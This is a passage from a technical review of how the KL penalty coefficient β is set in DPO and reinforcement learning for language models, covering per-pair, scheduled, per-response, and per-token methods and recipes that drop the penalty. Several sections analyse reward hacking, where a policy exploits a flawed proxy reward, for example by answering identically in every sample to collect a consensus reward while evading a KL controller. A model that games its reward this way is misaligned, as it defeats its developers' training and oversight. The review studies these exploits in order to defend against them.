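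With the ε of 0.01 that Lee and colleagues selected, β differs by at most about 2% between two pairs in the same step. The starting value that all pairs share can change much more over training, because the small changes compound. An epoch of 60,000 pairs in batches of 128 takes about 470 steps. If the pairs that call for a smaller β outnumber the others by 20 percentage points throughout, β falls by a factor of about 2.5. Much of the benefit could therefore come from changing the shared β rather than from setting β for each pair. A run that applied the shared value to every pair and ignored the individual tests would separate the two effects.

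Lee and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a reward model's rankings of responses to UltraFeedback prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and a length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. With ε-DPO instead of DPO, that score rose from 26.8% to 35.6% for Mistral and from 40.3% to 46.4% for Llama. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 0.9 points for Mistral and 4.1 for Llama.

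They also trained Google's Gemma-2-2B on HH at four starting values of β from 0.01 to 0.5, with all other shared settings fixed. The best ε-DPO run had a higher win rate than the best DPO run. This is better evidence than the AlpacaEval comparison because the same group ran both methods in the same way, but the judge was a reward model with no correction for length.

### MallowsPO: a value for each prompt

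A policy can be confident about a question that divides its users, so disagreement between people needs a different measure. *MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) takes one from Mallows' statistical model of rankings. In this model, people's rankings scatter around a central ranking, and a dispersion index φ between 0 and 1 describes how widely. When φ is near 0, almost everyone gives the central ranking, and when it is 1, every ranking is equally likely.

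In the version closest to DPO, this changes the loss for a pair to

$$-\log\sigma\big(-2\log\phi(x)\,\beta m\big),$$

so the prompt's effective coefficient is $-2\beta\log\phi(x)$. It equals β when φ is about 0.61, rises to 1.4β at φ = 0.5 and falls to 0.2β at φ = 0.9. "What is the capital of Kentucky?" gets a larger coefficient than "How do you get over a fear?"

Chen and colleagues can't observe φ directly, so they estimate it from the entropy of the model's next-token predictions along the two responses. They then scale the estimates so that the average coefficient equals β. On film reviews, almost all of the multipliers fall between 0.8 and 1.2, and MallowsPO performs about the same as DPO. The multipliers vary more on HH. The estimate matched the true dispersion in a synthetic test, but in a language model it measures the model's uncertainty rather than people's disagreement. For example,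 if a model were uncertain about the capital of Kentucky, the estimated dispersion would be high even though the question has one correct answer.

With Pythia-2.8B on HH, GPT-4 preferred MallowsPO to DPO in 57.7% of comparisons at β = 0.1 and in 50.7% at β = 0.5. Chen and colleagues then ran a more informative experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in which they tuned both methods over three values of β and two learning rates. These are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores:

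| β | Learning rate | DPO | MallowsPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 36.1 | 37.7 |
| 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 40.6 | 39.8 |
| 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 42.6 | 43.1 |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 37.1 | 37.4 |
| 0.05 | 10⁻⁶ | 40.1 | 41.1 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 27.4 | 29.7 |

MallowsPO scored higher than DPO in five of the six settings, by 0.8 points on average across all six. Tuning the constant β and the learning rate changed DPO's score by 15 points. At the setting where both methods scored highest, the dispersion index added 0.55 points. That is less than the standard deviation of about 0.8 that Chen and colleagues report for each score, although MallowsPO also had the higher average over ten random seeds. Comparing the best MallowsPO run with DPO at β = 0.1 would have shown a gain of 7 points, nearly all of it from tuning.

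### Which pairs should get the larger β?

The methods give conflicting answers:

| Method | What gets a larger β |
|---|---|
| β-DPO | Batches that the policy already separates widely |
| ε-DPO | Pairs that a stronger anchor would separate better, which tend to have small margins |
| MallowsPO | Prompts on which the model's predictions are concentrated |
| He and colleagues | Pairs with a large and certain difference in quality, as other language models judge it |

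*CHILLGuard* (2026), on a safety filter for Chinese text, sets β for each pair. Like β-DPO, it raises β where the policy already separates the responses widely, to concentrate training on borderline cases. Lee and colleagues also want to concentrate on confusing cases, but they raise β on those cases. Both can be right because the effect of raising β reverses at βm = 1.28. A higher β reduces the influence of a pair with a wide margin and increases the influence of a pair whose margin is near zero.

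By the same reasoning, β-DPO's treatment of close pairs looks mistaken. Wu and colleagues lower β on these pairs to allow larger updates, but near a margin of zero, lowering β shrinks the pair's gradient proportionally. Lee and colleagues suspect that this is why β-DPO failed when its rule was applied pair by pair. However, a lower β also keeps the pair contributing to training for longer, so it can still move the model further by the end of a long run.

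Wrong labels make β harder to choose. If the policy favors the correct response by 5 nats but the label is reversed, the margin for the labeled pair is −5, and a β of 0.5 pushes the policy in the wrong direction more than seven times as hard as a β of 0.1. A large β on a doubtful pair therefore does the most damage early in training, even though it sounds cautious. For this reason, He and colleagues give doubtful pairs a small β.

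The margin is also a doubtful guide to quality. Lee and colleagues found a pair with a very large margin whose label looked wrong, and another with a very negative margin whose preferred response was plainly better. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three families of 7-billion-parameter models at many fixed values of β. In one family, LLaMA-2, wider preference margins went with worse performance on logic questions (a correlation of −0.91). That correlation is across training runs, not pairs, but it is a reason not to treat a wide margin as a sign that training has gone well.

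Some researchers would keep β fixed and add a target $\gamma_i$ for each pair, with the loss $-\log\sigma(\beta m-\gamma_i)$. A pair then keeps contributing substantially to training until its margin is well past $\gamma_i/\beta$. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does this, so β still converts log-probability ratios into units of reward. Papers again disagree about which pairs should get the larger targets. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) gives larger targets to stronger preferences, while Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, give the smallest targets to the most clearly separated pairs. Liao and colleagues also argue that β only rescales the gradient and so can't change where training ends up, but their own formula contradicts this because β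 also appears inside σ. In the example of 90% agreement, β alone determines whether the policy settles at 22 nats or 4.4.

*MixDPO* (2026) questions whether a pair has one correct strength at all, and treats it as a random quantity that varies across a population.

### Against a tuned constant

The gains remain after controlling for length. β-DPO raised Mistral's length-controlled score by 2.6 points but lowered its raw win rate by 1.2, and ε-DPO improved both scores on both models. The fixed-β baselines are a bigger problem than length.

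For Mistral, Wu and colleagues report a length-controlled score of 21.0 for DPO and 23.6 for β-DPO. Lee and colleagues, who follow the same published setup, give DPO 26.8, a figure taken from the report on another method, SimPO. β-DPO therefore scored below the stronger DPO baseline. On Llama, the two baselines agree to within 0.2 points, so β-DPO's gain of 2.9 points barely depends on which one is used. The comparison for ε-DPO is fairer, since the DPO score came from the best β in the SimPO report. However, Lee and colleagues searched twelve combinations of learning rate and ε for their own method and did not rerun DPO on these models.

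Liao and colleagues report length-controlled scores for several methods in one table. "Base" models were fine-tuned only on example chats, and "Instruct" models are the developers' official releases.

| Method | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama-3 Base | Llama-3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| β-DPO | 15.7 | 23.6 | 23.5 | 43.4 |
| ε-DPO | 22.0 | 35.6 | 26.0 | 46.4 |
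| SimPO (no reference model) | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| Liao and colleagues (no reference model) | 22.3 | 38.1 | 25.2 | 49.1 |

The Instruct scores for β-DPO and ε-DPO match those in the original papers to the first decimal, so they are not an independent check. The Base scores add evidence for ε-DPO, which leads DPO by 7 to 8 points in both columns. But two methods with no reference model score about as well, so it is doubtful that a better-placed anchor explains the lead. On six tests of instruction following, reasoning and knowledge, the Instruct models trained with ε-DPO averaged only 0.5 and 1.1 points more than those trained with DPO.

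Tuning a constant β takes some care. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) tried six values from 0.001 to 0.1 for DPO, using the best learning rate for each, and selected 0.05, 0.01, 0.003 and 0.005 in different setups. Pollanen found that Mistral-7B did well on logic questions only in a narrow band around 0.01, which a coarse search could miss. Pollanen also found that the harm from a large β persisted after β was lowered, which is a risk for any method that changes β during training.

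Very small values of β have a drawback that average scores can hide. In *Less is More* (2025), models trained for two epochs at β = 0.01 on 6,000 selected pairs answered most questions normally but sometimes produced repeated or chaotic tokens. In the Mistral run, the log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −400 to −1,400, while that of the rejected ones fell from −600 to −4,600. The loss depends only on the difference between the two, so the widening gap lowered it even as the preferred responses became less likely.

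He and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test, because they compared pair-specific values with both a tuned constant and random values. Three language models rated how large the difference between the responses was in each of 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs, and how confident they were that the label was right. Each rated every pair under three different prompts. A pair's β is 0.03 plus 0.27 times the product of size and confidence, so a clear factual error (0.8 and 0.9) gets 0.22 and a doubtful difference in style (0.2 and 0.5) gets 0.06. The values stay fixed throughout training. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores were:

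| Setting of β | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.8 | 39.0 | 13.7 | 30.7 |
| Random for each pair | 6.0 | 39.4 | – | 32.0 |
| From all ratings combined | 6.8 | 41.0 | – | 34.2 |
| From the best choice of raters and prompts | 7.6 | 42.2 | 31.2 | 34.2 |
| Best constant | 7.5 | 41.1 | 32.6 | 34.8 |

The ratings carry information, since they beat random values on all three models that have both results. But the combined ratings never beat the constant, and the best choice of raters and prompts beat it on two models and lost on two. The comparison also favored that choice, because He and colleagues picked it from at least nine candidates by its score on the benchmark itself, while the constant was the best of only three values, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The careful search described above covered values up to 0.1, so a smaller constant might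 have done better still.

He and colleagues make a more modest argument that fits these results. The combined ratings came within 0.7 points of the best constant on every model that used them, without a separate search for each model. Other developers can reuse the roughly 540,000 ratings once they have been produced. The best constant, however, changes from model to model, and each search for it takes several training runs.

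## Changing the strength during reinforcement learning

Unlike DPO, which trains on a fixed set of pairs, reinforcement learning generates new responses at every step. The training program can therefore measure how far the policy has moved, how well it scores and how certain its token predictions are, and adjust β accordingly. Some methods change β over the course of a run, some from one response to the next, and some from token to token. Many beat their baselines, but it is usually unclear how much of the gain comes from varying β and how much from a lower average β.

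### Steering toward a target distance

In the oldest method, the designer chooses a KL budget and the training program finds the coefficient. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β by

$$\beta_{\text{new}}=\beta_{\text{old}}\,(1+0.1\,e),\qquad e=\frac{D}{D^{*}}-1,$$

where $D$ is the measured KL divergence and $D^{*}$ is the target. The error $e$ is the relative deviation from the target, and the program cuts it off at 20% in either direction. Suppose the target is 6 nats. If the policy is at 6.6 nats, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 9 nats the full error would be 0.5, but the formula uses 0.2 and β rises by 2%. Since 2% is the most that β can change in one update, doubling it takes about 35 updates. One of their style runs had nearly 2,000 batches, so with one update per batch the cutoff slows the controller but hardly restricts where β can end up.

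β settles only when the measured divergence equals the target. The same condition defines the shared price for an average KL budget, so the controller finds that price by trial and error. It still applies one β to every prompt. A designer who wanted separate budgets for mathematics and writing could run one controller for each, without first working out their reward scales or success rates, because the controllers would compensate for both.

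The controller also let Ziegler and colleagues compare runs at the same distance from the reference model, which using the same β had not guaranteed. In their sentiment task, policies that moved further from the reference model earned more reward but wrote less natural text, so comparing the rewards of runs at different distances would be misleading.

The controller can weaken the anchor too much at the start of a run. The policy starts out identical to the reference model, so the divergence is far below its target and β falls by 2% per update. If the divergence takes 100 updates to get within 20% of the target, β drops to 13% of its initial value, and the anchor is at its weakest just as the divergence approaches the target. *Pixelis* (2026), on a model that reasons about images, uses a controller that also responds to the accumulated error and to the latest change in the error. It aims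 to keep the divergence per token between 0.10 and 0.20, and the paper reports that the divergence settles faster and overshoots less than with purely proportional updates.

Lambert reports that, despite such refinements, most developers have gone back to a small constant β or no penalty. One likely reason is that a developer who trains a single model for release has less need to match distances across runs. A controller also replaces one number with several, including a target that is no easier to choose than β. Long reasoning makes the target harder to set because total divergence grows with response length. If the divergence is a steady 0.001 nats per token, a controller with a 6-nat target would loosen the anchor on 2,000-token responses and tighten it on 10,000-token ones.

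### Following the progress of training

A schedule changes β at preset steps, not in response to measurements. In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 4 models to answer questions by querying databases. They set β to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. They aimed to keep the policy exploring early in training by preserving its entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens.

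On the smaller of their two models, they compared this schedule with a β of zero throughout. Without a penalty, entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10, collapsing within 40 steps, and accuracy stalled. With the schedule, entropy fell only to 0.20 and the model was still learning after step 100. The schedule raised final accuracy by 2.09 percentage points when the model gave a single answer and by 1.96 points with a majority vote over 16 samples. Reinforcement learning added 3.33 points to this model's accuracy in all. Much of that gain therefore seems to depend on the early anchor.

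The experiment does not show that lowering β helps, because Kakkar and colleagues did not compare the schedule with a constant β of 0.005 or 0.001. After step 80 the objective no longer includes the reference model, which then affects the final policy only through its influence on earlier training. That may be enough if the main danger is an early loss of variety, but it offers little protection against a flawed reward, which the policy can still exploit at step 200.

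*Dropout-GRPO* (2026) lowers β in proportion to the learning rate, so halving the learning rate cuts the pull toward the reference model at each step to a quarter. It argues that the KL gradient keeps pointing back toward the reference model, so under a fixed β the policy eventually stops where this gradient cancels the reward gradient. But that stopping point is the optimum of the penalized objective, which is where a fixed β is supposed to hold the policy. Lowering β over the run therefore means choosing a weaker anchor for the final model.

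Lin, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *FG-ExPO*, move β in the other direction and raise it as the policy improves. If $a$ is the share of correct responses in the current batch, their coefficient is

$$\beta_{\text{eff}}=\beta\,\frac{1+\tanh(a)}{2}.$$

They argue that the reference model is a poor guide while the policy is failing, and that drift does more harm when the policy is succeeding. With their base value of 0.02, the coefficient is 0.010 when every response is wrong and 0.0176 when every response is right. If accuracy rises from 30% to 70% during a run, the coefficient rises only from 0.0129 to 0.0160.

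The rule thus never reaches the baseline's constant β of 0.02. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it raised the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, from 74.0% to 75.2%. All the gain came from AIME 2025, where the model solved three more of the 30 problems. Scores on two other benchmarks did not change, and scores on the remaining three fell slightly. A constant β of about 0.014 might have done as well.

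Sometimes a program has to adapt β because nobody knows the scale of the reward. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model learns from how reinforcement learning changed a teacher's log-probabilities. By the formula for the optimal policy, that change equals the teacher's reward divided by the β used to train the teacher, plus a constant for each prompt. Neither the reward nor that β can be recovered from the teacher's two checkpoints, so a fixed coefficient for the student is unlikely to suit every teacher. The program therefore adjusts the coefficient based on the sign of the average training signal.

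### A coefficient for each response

In *GuirlVG*, Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to locate the on-screen element that matches an instruction. They multiply the penalty coefficient β by the response's reward divided by the maximum possible reward. A response can earn 1 for its format and 1 for its location, so β is halved if the format is right but the location is wrong, and stays at its full value if both are right. They argue that high-reward responses are the most likely to cause over-optimization, while the ordinary penalty does not necessarily grow with the reward.

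Write $r$ for the reward, $m$ for its maximum and $d$ for the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. Before any normalization, the penalized reward is

$$r-\frac{r}{m}\,\beta d=r\left(1-\frac{\beta d}{m}\right).$$

Each nat therefore costs a fixed fraction of the reward instead of a fixed amount, and a response with no reward pays nothing. After 500 training steps, the accuracies were:

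| β | Multiplied by the reward's share of its maximum? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | No | 83.4% |
| 0 | No | 84.7% |
| 0.0001 | No | 85.6% |
| 0.0001 | Yes | 87.4% |
| 0.000001 | Yes | 77.5% |

The factor gained 1.8 points over the best of three constants, but the last row makes that gain hard to trust. Its coefficient of at most one millionth is almost the same as no anchor, yet that run scored 7.2 points below the run with β at zero. Chance differences between runs could explain this gap, in which case they would be larger than the gain from the factor. Changing the number of responses per prompt from six to eight also lowered the score by 3.5 points. Even at a β of 0.0001, the penalty for a response 10 nats from the reference model is only 0.001, while the normalized rewards are typically around 1.

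GARDO uses doubt about the reward instead of the reward itself. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, worked on image diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps, so their results may not carry over to language models. They argue that only images with a falsely high proxy reward need an anchor. To find them, the program ranks each image within its batch by the proxy and by two other reward models that play no part in the training reward. The uncertainty score is

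$$U=w_{\text{proxy}}-\tfrac12\,(w_1+w_2),$$

where each $w$ is the share of the batch that the image beats on that model. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 20% and 30% on the other two has a score of 0.70. If it beats 80% and 90% on the others, its score is 0.10. The program applies the KL penalty only to the images with the highest scores, about 10% of them.

One experiment rewarded legible text in the image. After 600 steps, the results were:

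| Training | Text accuracy (proxy) | Held-out preference score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No anchor | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| β = 0.01 on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Gate, β = 0.04 | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| Gate, β = 0.04, with a diversity bonus | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

The gated runs learned the proxy task almost as well as the unanchored run and lost less quality. The gate alone did little for diversity, as expected, because nothing stops the policy from concentrating on images that aren't penalized. On a second task, which tested object counts and spatial relations, the gated run with the bonus reached a proxy score of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for a uniform anchor with β at 0.01 on every image. But the gated run's held-out preference score was 9.27, below the starting model's 9.70, while the uniform anchor reached 10.17.

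The gate's contribution is uncertain because two other things also changed. The gated runs replaced the reference model from time to time, and their average β was lower. A β of 0.04 on a tenth of the images averages 0.004 per image, so a uniform β of 0.004 would have been a fairer comparison than 0.01.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) goes further and suppresses the reward update itself where the reward model is unreliable. According to the paper, a KL penalty controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction. The usefulness of an uncertainty signal also depends on the method that produces it. In summarization experiments with a one-billion-parameter policy, the paper's method had a win rate of 60%, compared with about 6% for a baseline that used three reward models to estimate uncertainty.

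### A coefficient for each token

Most tokens in a response are almost fully predictable from the ones before, but a few determine whether the response succeeds. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied this with a small GPT-2 model that had learned to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit addition, rewarding only correct sums. The model's errors clustered at the tokens where it had to handle the extra digit, and an error there always made the answer wrong. The pretrained model was also noticeably less certain at these critical tokens than elsewhere.

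Their method multiplies the penalty at each position by a power of the reference model's certainty,

$$\left(\frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}}\right)^{k},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of its next-token distribution and $H_{\max}$ is the largest possible entropy. For the seven-digit model, certainty was about 0.13 lower at critical tokens than the average elsewhere. If certainty elsewhere is close to 1, a power of 1 reduces the penalty at a critical token by only 13%, while a power of 10 reduces it by three quarters. With the weighted penalty, the model learned to make the right choice at critical tokens and kept doing so. With the standard penalty, its probability of choosing correctly often slipped back to where it started.

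The method fails if the reference model is confidently wrong, because the penalty is then strongest at the token that has to change. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address overconfidence.

Archer, the method in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), applies a similar idea to modern reasoning models. It treats the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each response as reasoning tokens and the rest as knowledge tokens. High-entropy tokens are often words that connect steps of an argument, while low-entropy ones tend to state facts or complete a word. β is zero for reasoning tokens and 0.001 for knowledge tokens. Liu and colleagues set the entropy threshold within each response because a threshold for the whole batch could label as few as 4% of the tokens in a low-entropy response as reasoning tokens.

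On a programming benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with these settings. With no penalty on knowledge tokens, it scored 26.6%, its entropy fell quickly, and its responses became repetitive. With a penalty of 0.005, it learned more slowly and scored 26.2%. These results are good evidence for a small anchor on most tokens, but weaker evidence for exempting reasoning tokens, because those had no penalty in any of the three runs. However, Liu and colleagues report that a uniform penalty slows learning and lowers final performance.

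Archer also clips reasoning tokens less tightly, which loosens the sampler trust region, a separate limit from the anchor to the reference model. With the same clipping range for both kinds of token, the score was 27.7%, so part of Archer's advantage comes from the looser clipping. *KLip-PPO* (2026) shows that ordinary clipping already acts like a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample. The coefficient is zero for most samples and just large enough to cancel the update for those that have already moved too far.

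A continuous version in Huang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *MGE-PO*, raises the penalty where entropy is below the batch average and lowers it where entropy is above. Such weights have a theoretical advantage over factors that depend on the response. All candidates for the next token at a position share the same weight $w$, so if each candidate $v$ has a fixed value $Q(v)$, the best distribution at that position keeps the familiar form

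$$\pi^*(v)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)\,\exp\!\big(Q(v)/(\beta w)\big).$$

Halving $w$ doubles the shift in the log-odds between any two candidates. If the coefficient instead depends on the response's reward, it can differ between two responses to the same prompt. The penalty is then no longer β times a KL divergence, and the formula for the optimal policy doesn't apply. Huang and colleagues do not isolate the effect of their weights on accuracy. Their full method used a β of 0.001, while the GRPO baseline used 0.04.

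*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also uses a stronger anchor for low-entropy tokens, but its reason is that these tokens are the most prone to losing more entropy, which would end exploration.

Researchers agree less about how to treat important tokens. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) puts the strictest penalty on them, arguing that they contribute most to the reward and are therefore the most open to exploitation. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) also keeps the full penalty on tokens that are essential to the reasoning. It removes the penalty only from redundant tokens in responses that exceed a length limit, and discourages those tokens directly. Vassoyan and colleagues would loosen the anchor on a decisive token if the reference model is uncertain at that point.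 They are mainly concerned that the policy will never find the right answer, but a designer with an unreliable reward has more reason to worry that the policy will exploit it.

### Where the signals disagree

Measured KL tells the program how far the policy has gone, and the other signals are guesses about whether it should go further. Suppose a program scores responses as pass or fail and can apply GuirlVG's reward factor, GARDO's gate or entropy weights. They would set the anchor as follows:

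| Response | Reward factor | Uncertainty gate | Entropy weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success, low entropy | Full | None | Above average |
| Real success, high entropy | Full | None | Below average |
| Failure, low entropy | None | None | Above average |
| Exploit that the other reward models rate poorly, low entropy | Full | Full | Above average |
| Exploit that also deceives the other reward models, low entropy | Full | None | Above average |

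The reward factor and the gate both apply the full penalty to an exploit that the gate detects. But the reward factor doesn't distinguish a deserved high score from a false one, so it also applies the full penalty to real successes. If the other reward models are sound, the gate works better for those successes.

The disagreement over confident failures may matter more often. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, wrong responses with relatively low entropy made up 45.5% of responses at the start of training and 37.2% after ordinary GRPO. Entropy weights would strengthen the anchor on much of this text, while the reward factor would remove the anchor. If the checker is right, training should make these responses less probable, and a strong anchor resists that change. Liu and colleagues themselves call entropy only a heuristic proxy for a token's role.

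A KL controller can also conflict with all of these signals, since it raises β for the whole batch when the average distance exceeds the target, even if the distance grew because the policy learned to solve hard problems. Signals that follow progress also conflict with each other. Over a successful run, Kakkar and colleagues' schedule reduces β to zero, while Lin and colleagues' rule increases it.

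### When the proxy sets its own restraint

The main objection to setting β from the reward is that the anchor is there partly because the reward may be wrong. An error in the reward can then also distort the safeguard against it. Lin and colleagues' rule, for example, loosens the anchor when measured accuracy is low. If measured accuracy is low because the tests reject good programs, the policy gets more freedom to optimize a faulty score. Lin and colleagues tested the rule only on mathematics with pass/fail checks and leave noisier rewards as an open question.

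A defender can reply that both Lin and colleagues' rule and GuirlVG's factor strengthen the anchor as the proxy rises, so they restrain an exploit more as it succeeds. Loosening the anchor on high-scoring responses would be far more dangerous. However, both rules also slow learning from real successes. Their protection is limited too, because they multiply β by at most 1, so neither can restrain an exploit more than the original constant would.

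Another reply is to use signals that do not depend on the reward, such as measured KL or entropy. The proxy can't corrupt these directly, but they can miss an exploit that needs only a small change to the policy. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyzes a reward for agreeing with the most common answer among the policy's own samples. The policy can collect this reward by giving the same final answer in every sample, without changing its reasoning. If that adds 1 nat of KL on each of five answer tokens, the total is 5 nats, whereas 0.05 nats on each of 1,000 reasoning tokens would total 50. A controller with a target of 6 nats would not tighten the anchor in response to the change in answers.

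GARDO addresses this by using additional reward models whose scores the policy is not directly trained to raise. This works only if their mistakes differ from the proxy's. The gate also creates some indirect pressure to exploit those mistakes, because the penalty restrains only the images these models rate poorly. A designer can watch for this with a further model that has no role in the reward or the gate, as He and colleagues did with the held-out preference score.

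Whatever signal sets β, a designer can limit the damage from errors in it by keeping β within fixed bounds. Lin and colleagues keep their factor above a positive minimum, 0.5 in their experiments, so the anchor is at least half as strong as the constant it replaced even if the accuracy signal is completely wrong. GARDO's gate and Archer's exemption for reasoning tokens have no minimum, so a misclassified image or token has no anchor.

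## The case for dropping or replacing the anchor

The methods covered so far choose β for a penalty on the policy's distance from the starting checkpoint. Several training recipes published in 2026 drop this penalty. Others keep the policy close to a different model. If their developers are right, the choice of reference model matters more than the strength of the anchor.

### Recipes without a penalty

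The Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University developed GLM-5, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters. They ran reinforcement learning in three stages: reasoning, then agent tasks, then general use. For the reasoning stage, they removed the KL penalty from an existing variant of GRPO "to accelerate RL improvement" (*GLM-5*, 2026). They trained a single policy on roughly equal shares of mathematics, science, code and tool-use problems, with pass/fail rewards. *GLM-5* reports stable and significant gains in all four domains but doesn't compare this run with one that kept the penalty, so it doesn't show whether removing the penalty sped up improvement.

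Lambert reports that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 without a KL penalty or a reference model. Omitting them saves computation, because a penalty requires running the reference model over every sampled response.

In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. Reinforcement learning raised a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 20.5% to 29.6%, but runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward overall, so the final recipe omits it (β = 0). The paper gives no figures for this trade-off.

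Whether the extra reward justified a less stable run depends on how long the developer wants to train. Ivison and colleagues evaluated a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the best one, so with a collapse at step 400 they lost only the improvement that the remaining steps might have brought. They expect longer runs to produce much better models. For such runs, a penalty that delays or softens a collapse could be worth using even if it lowers the reward somewhat.

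The penalty was worth keeping on another task. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that removing it easily led to collapse, and that a β of only 0.0001 prevented this. Such a small coefficient hardly limits the total distance from the reference model, but it may still act on extreme cases. In GRPO's usual k3 estimate, a sampled token that is 10,000 times less probable under the policy than under the reference model has a penalty of about 10,000, which is still about 1 after multiplying by 0.0001. If that training used k3, the penalty would have resisted sudden extreme changes while allowing steady drift.

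### Drift from the sampler

Lambert, who is also a co-author of *TMAX*, argues that the main problem in long agent tasks is drift from the sampler, not drift from the starting model. Training requires the probability each token had when the sampler chose it, but in large runs this probability is available only approximately. One program generates the text and another computes the updates, and numerical differences between them can give the same token different probabilities even when both use identical weights. Generation also runs in parallel with training, so the weights may change several times before a long response is finished.

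Small differences between policies matter more in long responses. Suppose two versions of a policy would choose different next tokens 0.1% of the time. Even if they drew the same random numbers, they would write the same 200-token response 82% of the time, but the same 10,000-token response less than once in 20,000 attempts. Ivison and colleagues saw no instability in pilot runs with fewer than five turns, and increasing instability after ten turns. Their terminal tasks often need more than 20 turns.

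An anchor to the reference model is a poor remedy for this. If two programs compute different probabilities for a token from the same weights, moving those weights toward the reference model won't remove the difference. The difference exists from the first update, when the policy is still identical to the reference model and the KL divergence between them is zero. A penalty can help indirectly by slowing the policy's changes, so older samples are less out of date. That may be why it made the collapses in Tmax less severe.

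GLM-5 provides good evidence that mismatch alone can ruin a run. For each token, the model's attention mechanism selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier positions. When the selection routines could give different results on the same input, performance fell drastically after a few steps and entropy dropped sharply. Switching to a deterministic routine solved the problem without changing the reward. Ivison and colleagues also reduced the mismatch, by computing the model's final layer at higher precision. Sampling 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 also made their training more stable.

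Developers deal with the remaining mismatch by leaving the worst-affected tokens out of the update. PPO and GRPO decide which tokens to restrain by the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when sampled. This ratio is a poor guide to how far the whole distribution has moved, because it reacts strongly to tiny changes in rare tokens and weakly to large changes in common ones. Ivison and colleagues use divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which instead measures

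$$D=\big|\pi(y_t)-\mu(y_t)\big|,$$

where $\pi(y_t)$ is the current probability of the sampled token given the text before it, and $\mu(y_t)$ is its probability under the sampler. If all the other tokens count as a single alternative, $D$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions, meaning the amount of probability that has moved from one outcome to the other. When $D$ exceeds a threshold (0.1 in Tmax) and the update would widen the gap, the program masks the token, so it contributes nothing to the update. The two rules can disagree in either direction:

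| Probability when sampled | Current probability | Ratio | D | Clipping at 20% | DPPO at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 2.00 | 0.0001 | Blocks further change | Allows it |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 1.60 | 0.03 | Blocks further change | Allows it |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.15 | Allows further change | Blocks it |

In the experiments of Ivison and colleagues, DPPO seemed to limit the extent of collapse compared with GRPO.

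The GLM-5 developers instead mask tokens based on the ratio between two probabilities. In the reasoning stage, they compare the probabilities that the generating and training programs give a token at the same weights, and drop the token if one is more than twice the other. (They call this bound β, but it is not a KL coefficient.) In the agent stage, they compare the token's probability under the current policy with the one recorded during generation, and drop the token whenever the ratio leaves a fixed range, even if the update would bring the two probabilities closer. They also discard responses that a much older version of the policy started generating.

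None of these masks limits how far the policy can eventually move from its starting point, but a sampler trust region slows that movement. Gao and colleagues noted that PPO's limit on each update makes the distance from the initial policy grow much more slowly. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, though they did not know why. A recipe with β at zero and a tight sampler trust region therefore still slows the policy's drift.

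### Moving the reference model

Reference resets keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. In theory, this is only a roundabout way to weaken the anchor. If every round of training reaches its optimum, each one multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(reward/β), so after k rounds

$$\pi_k\;\propto\;\pi_{k-1}\,e^{r/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{kr/\beta}.$$

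This is the optimal policy for a fixed reference model and a coefficient of β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should therefore end at the same policy as one long run at β = 0.06.

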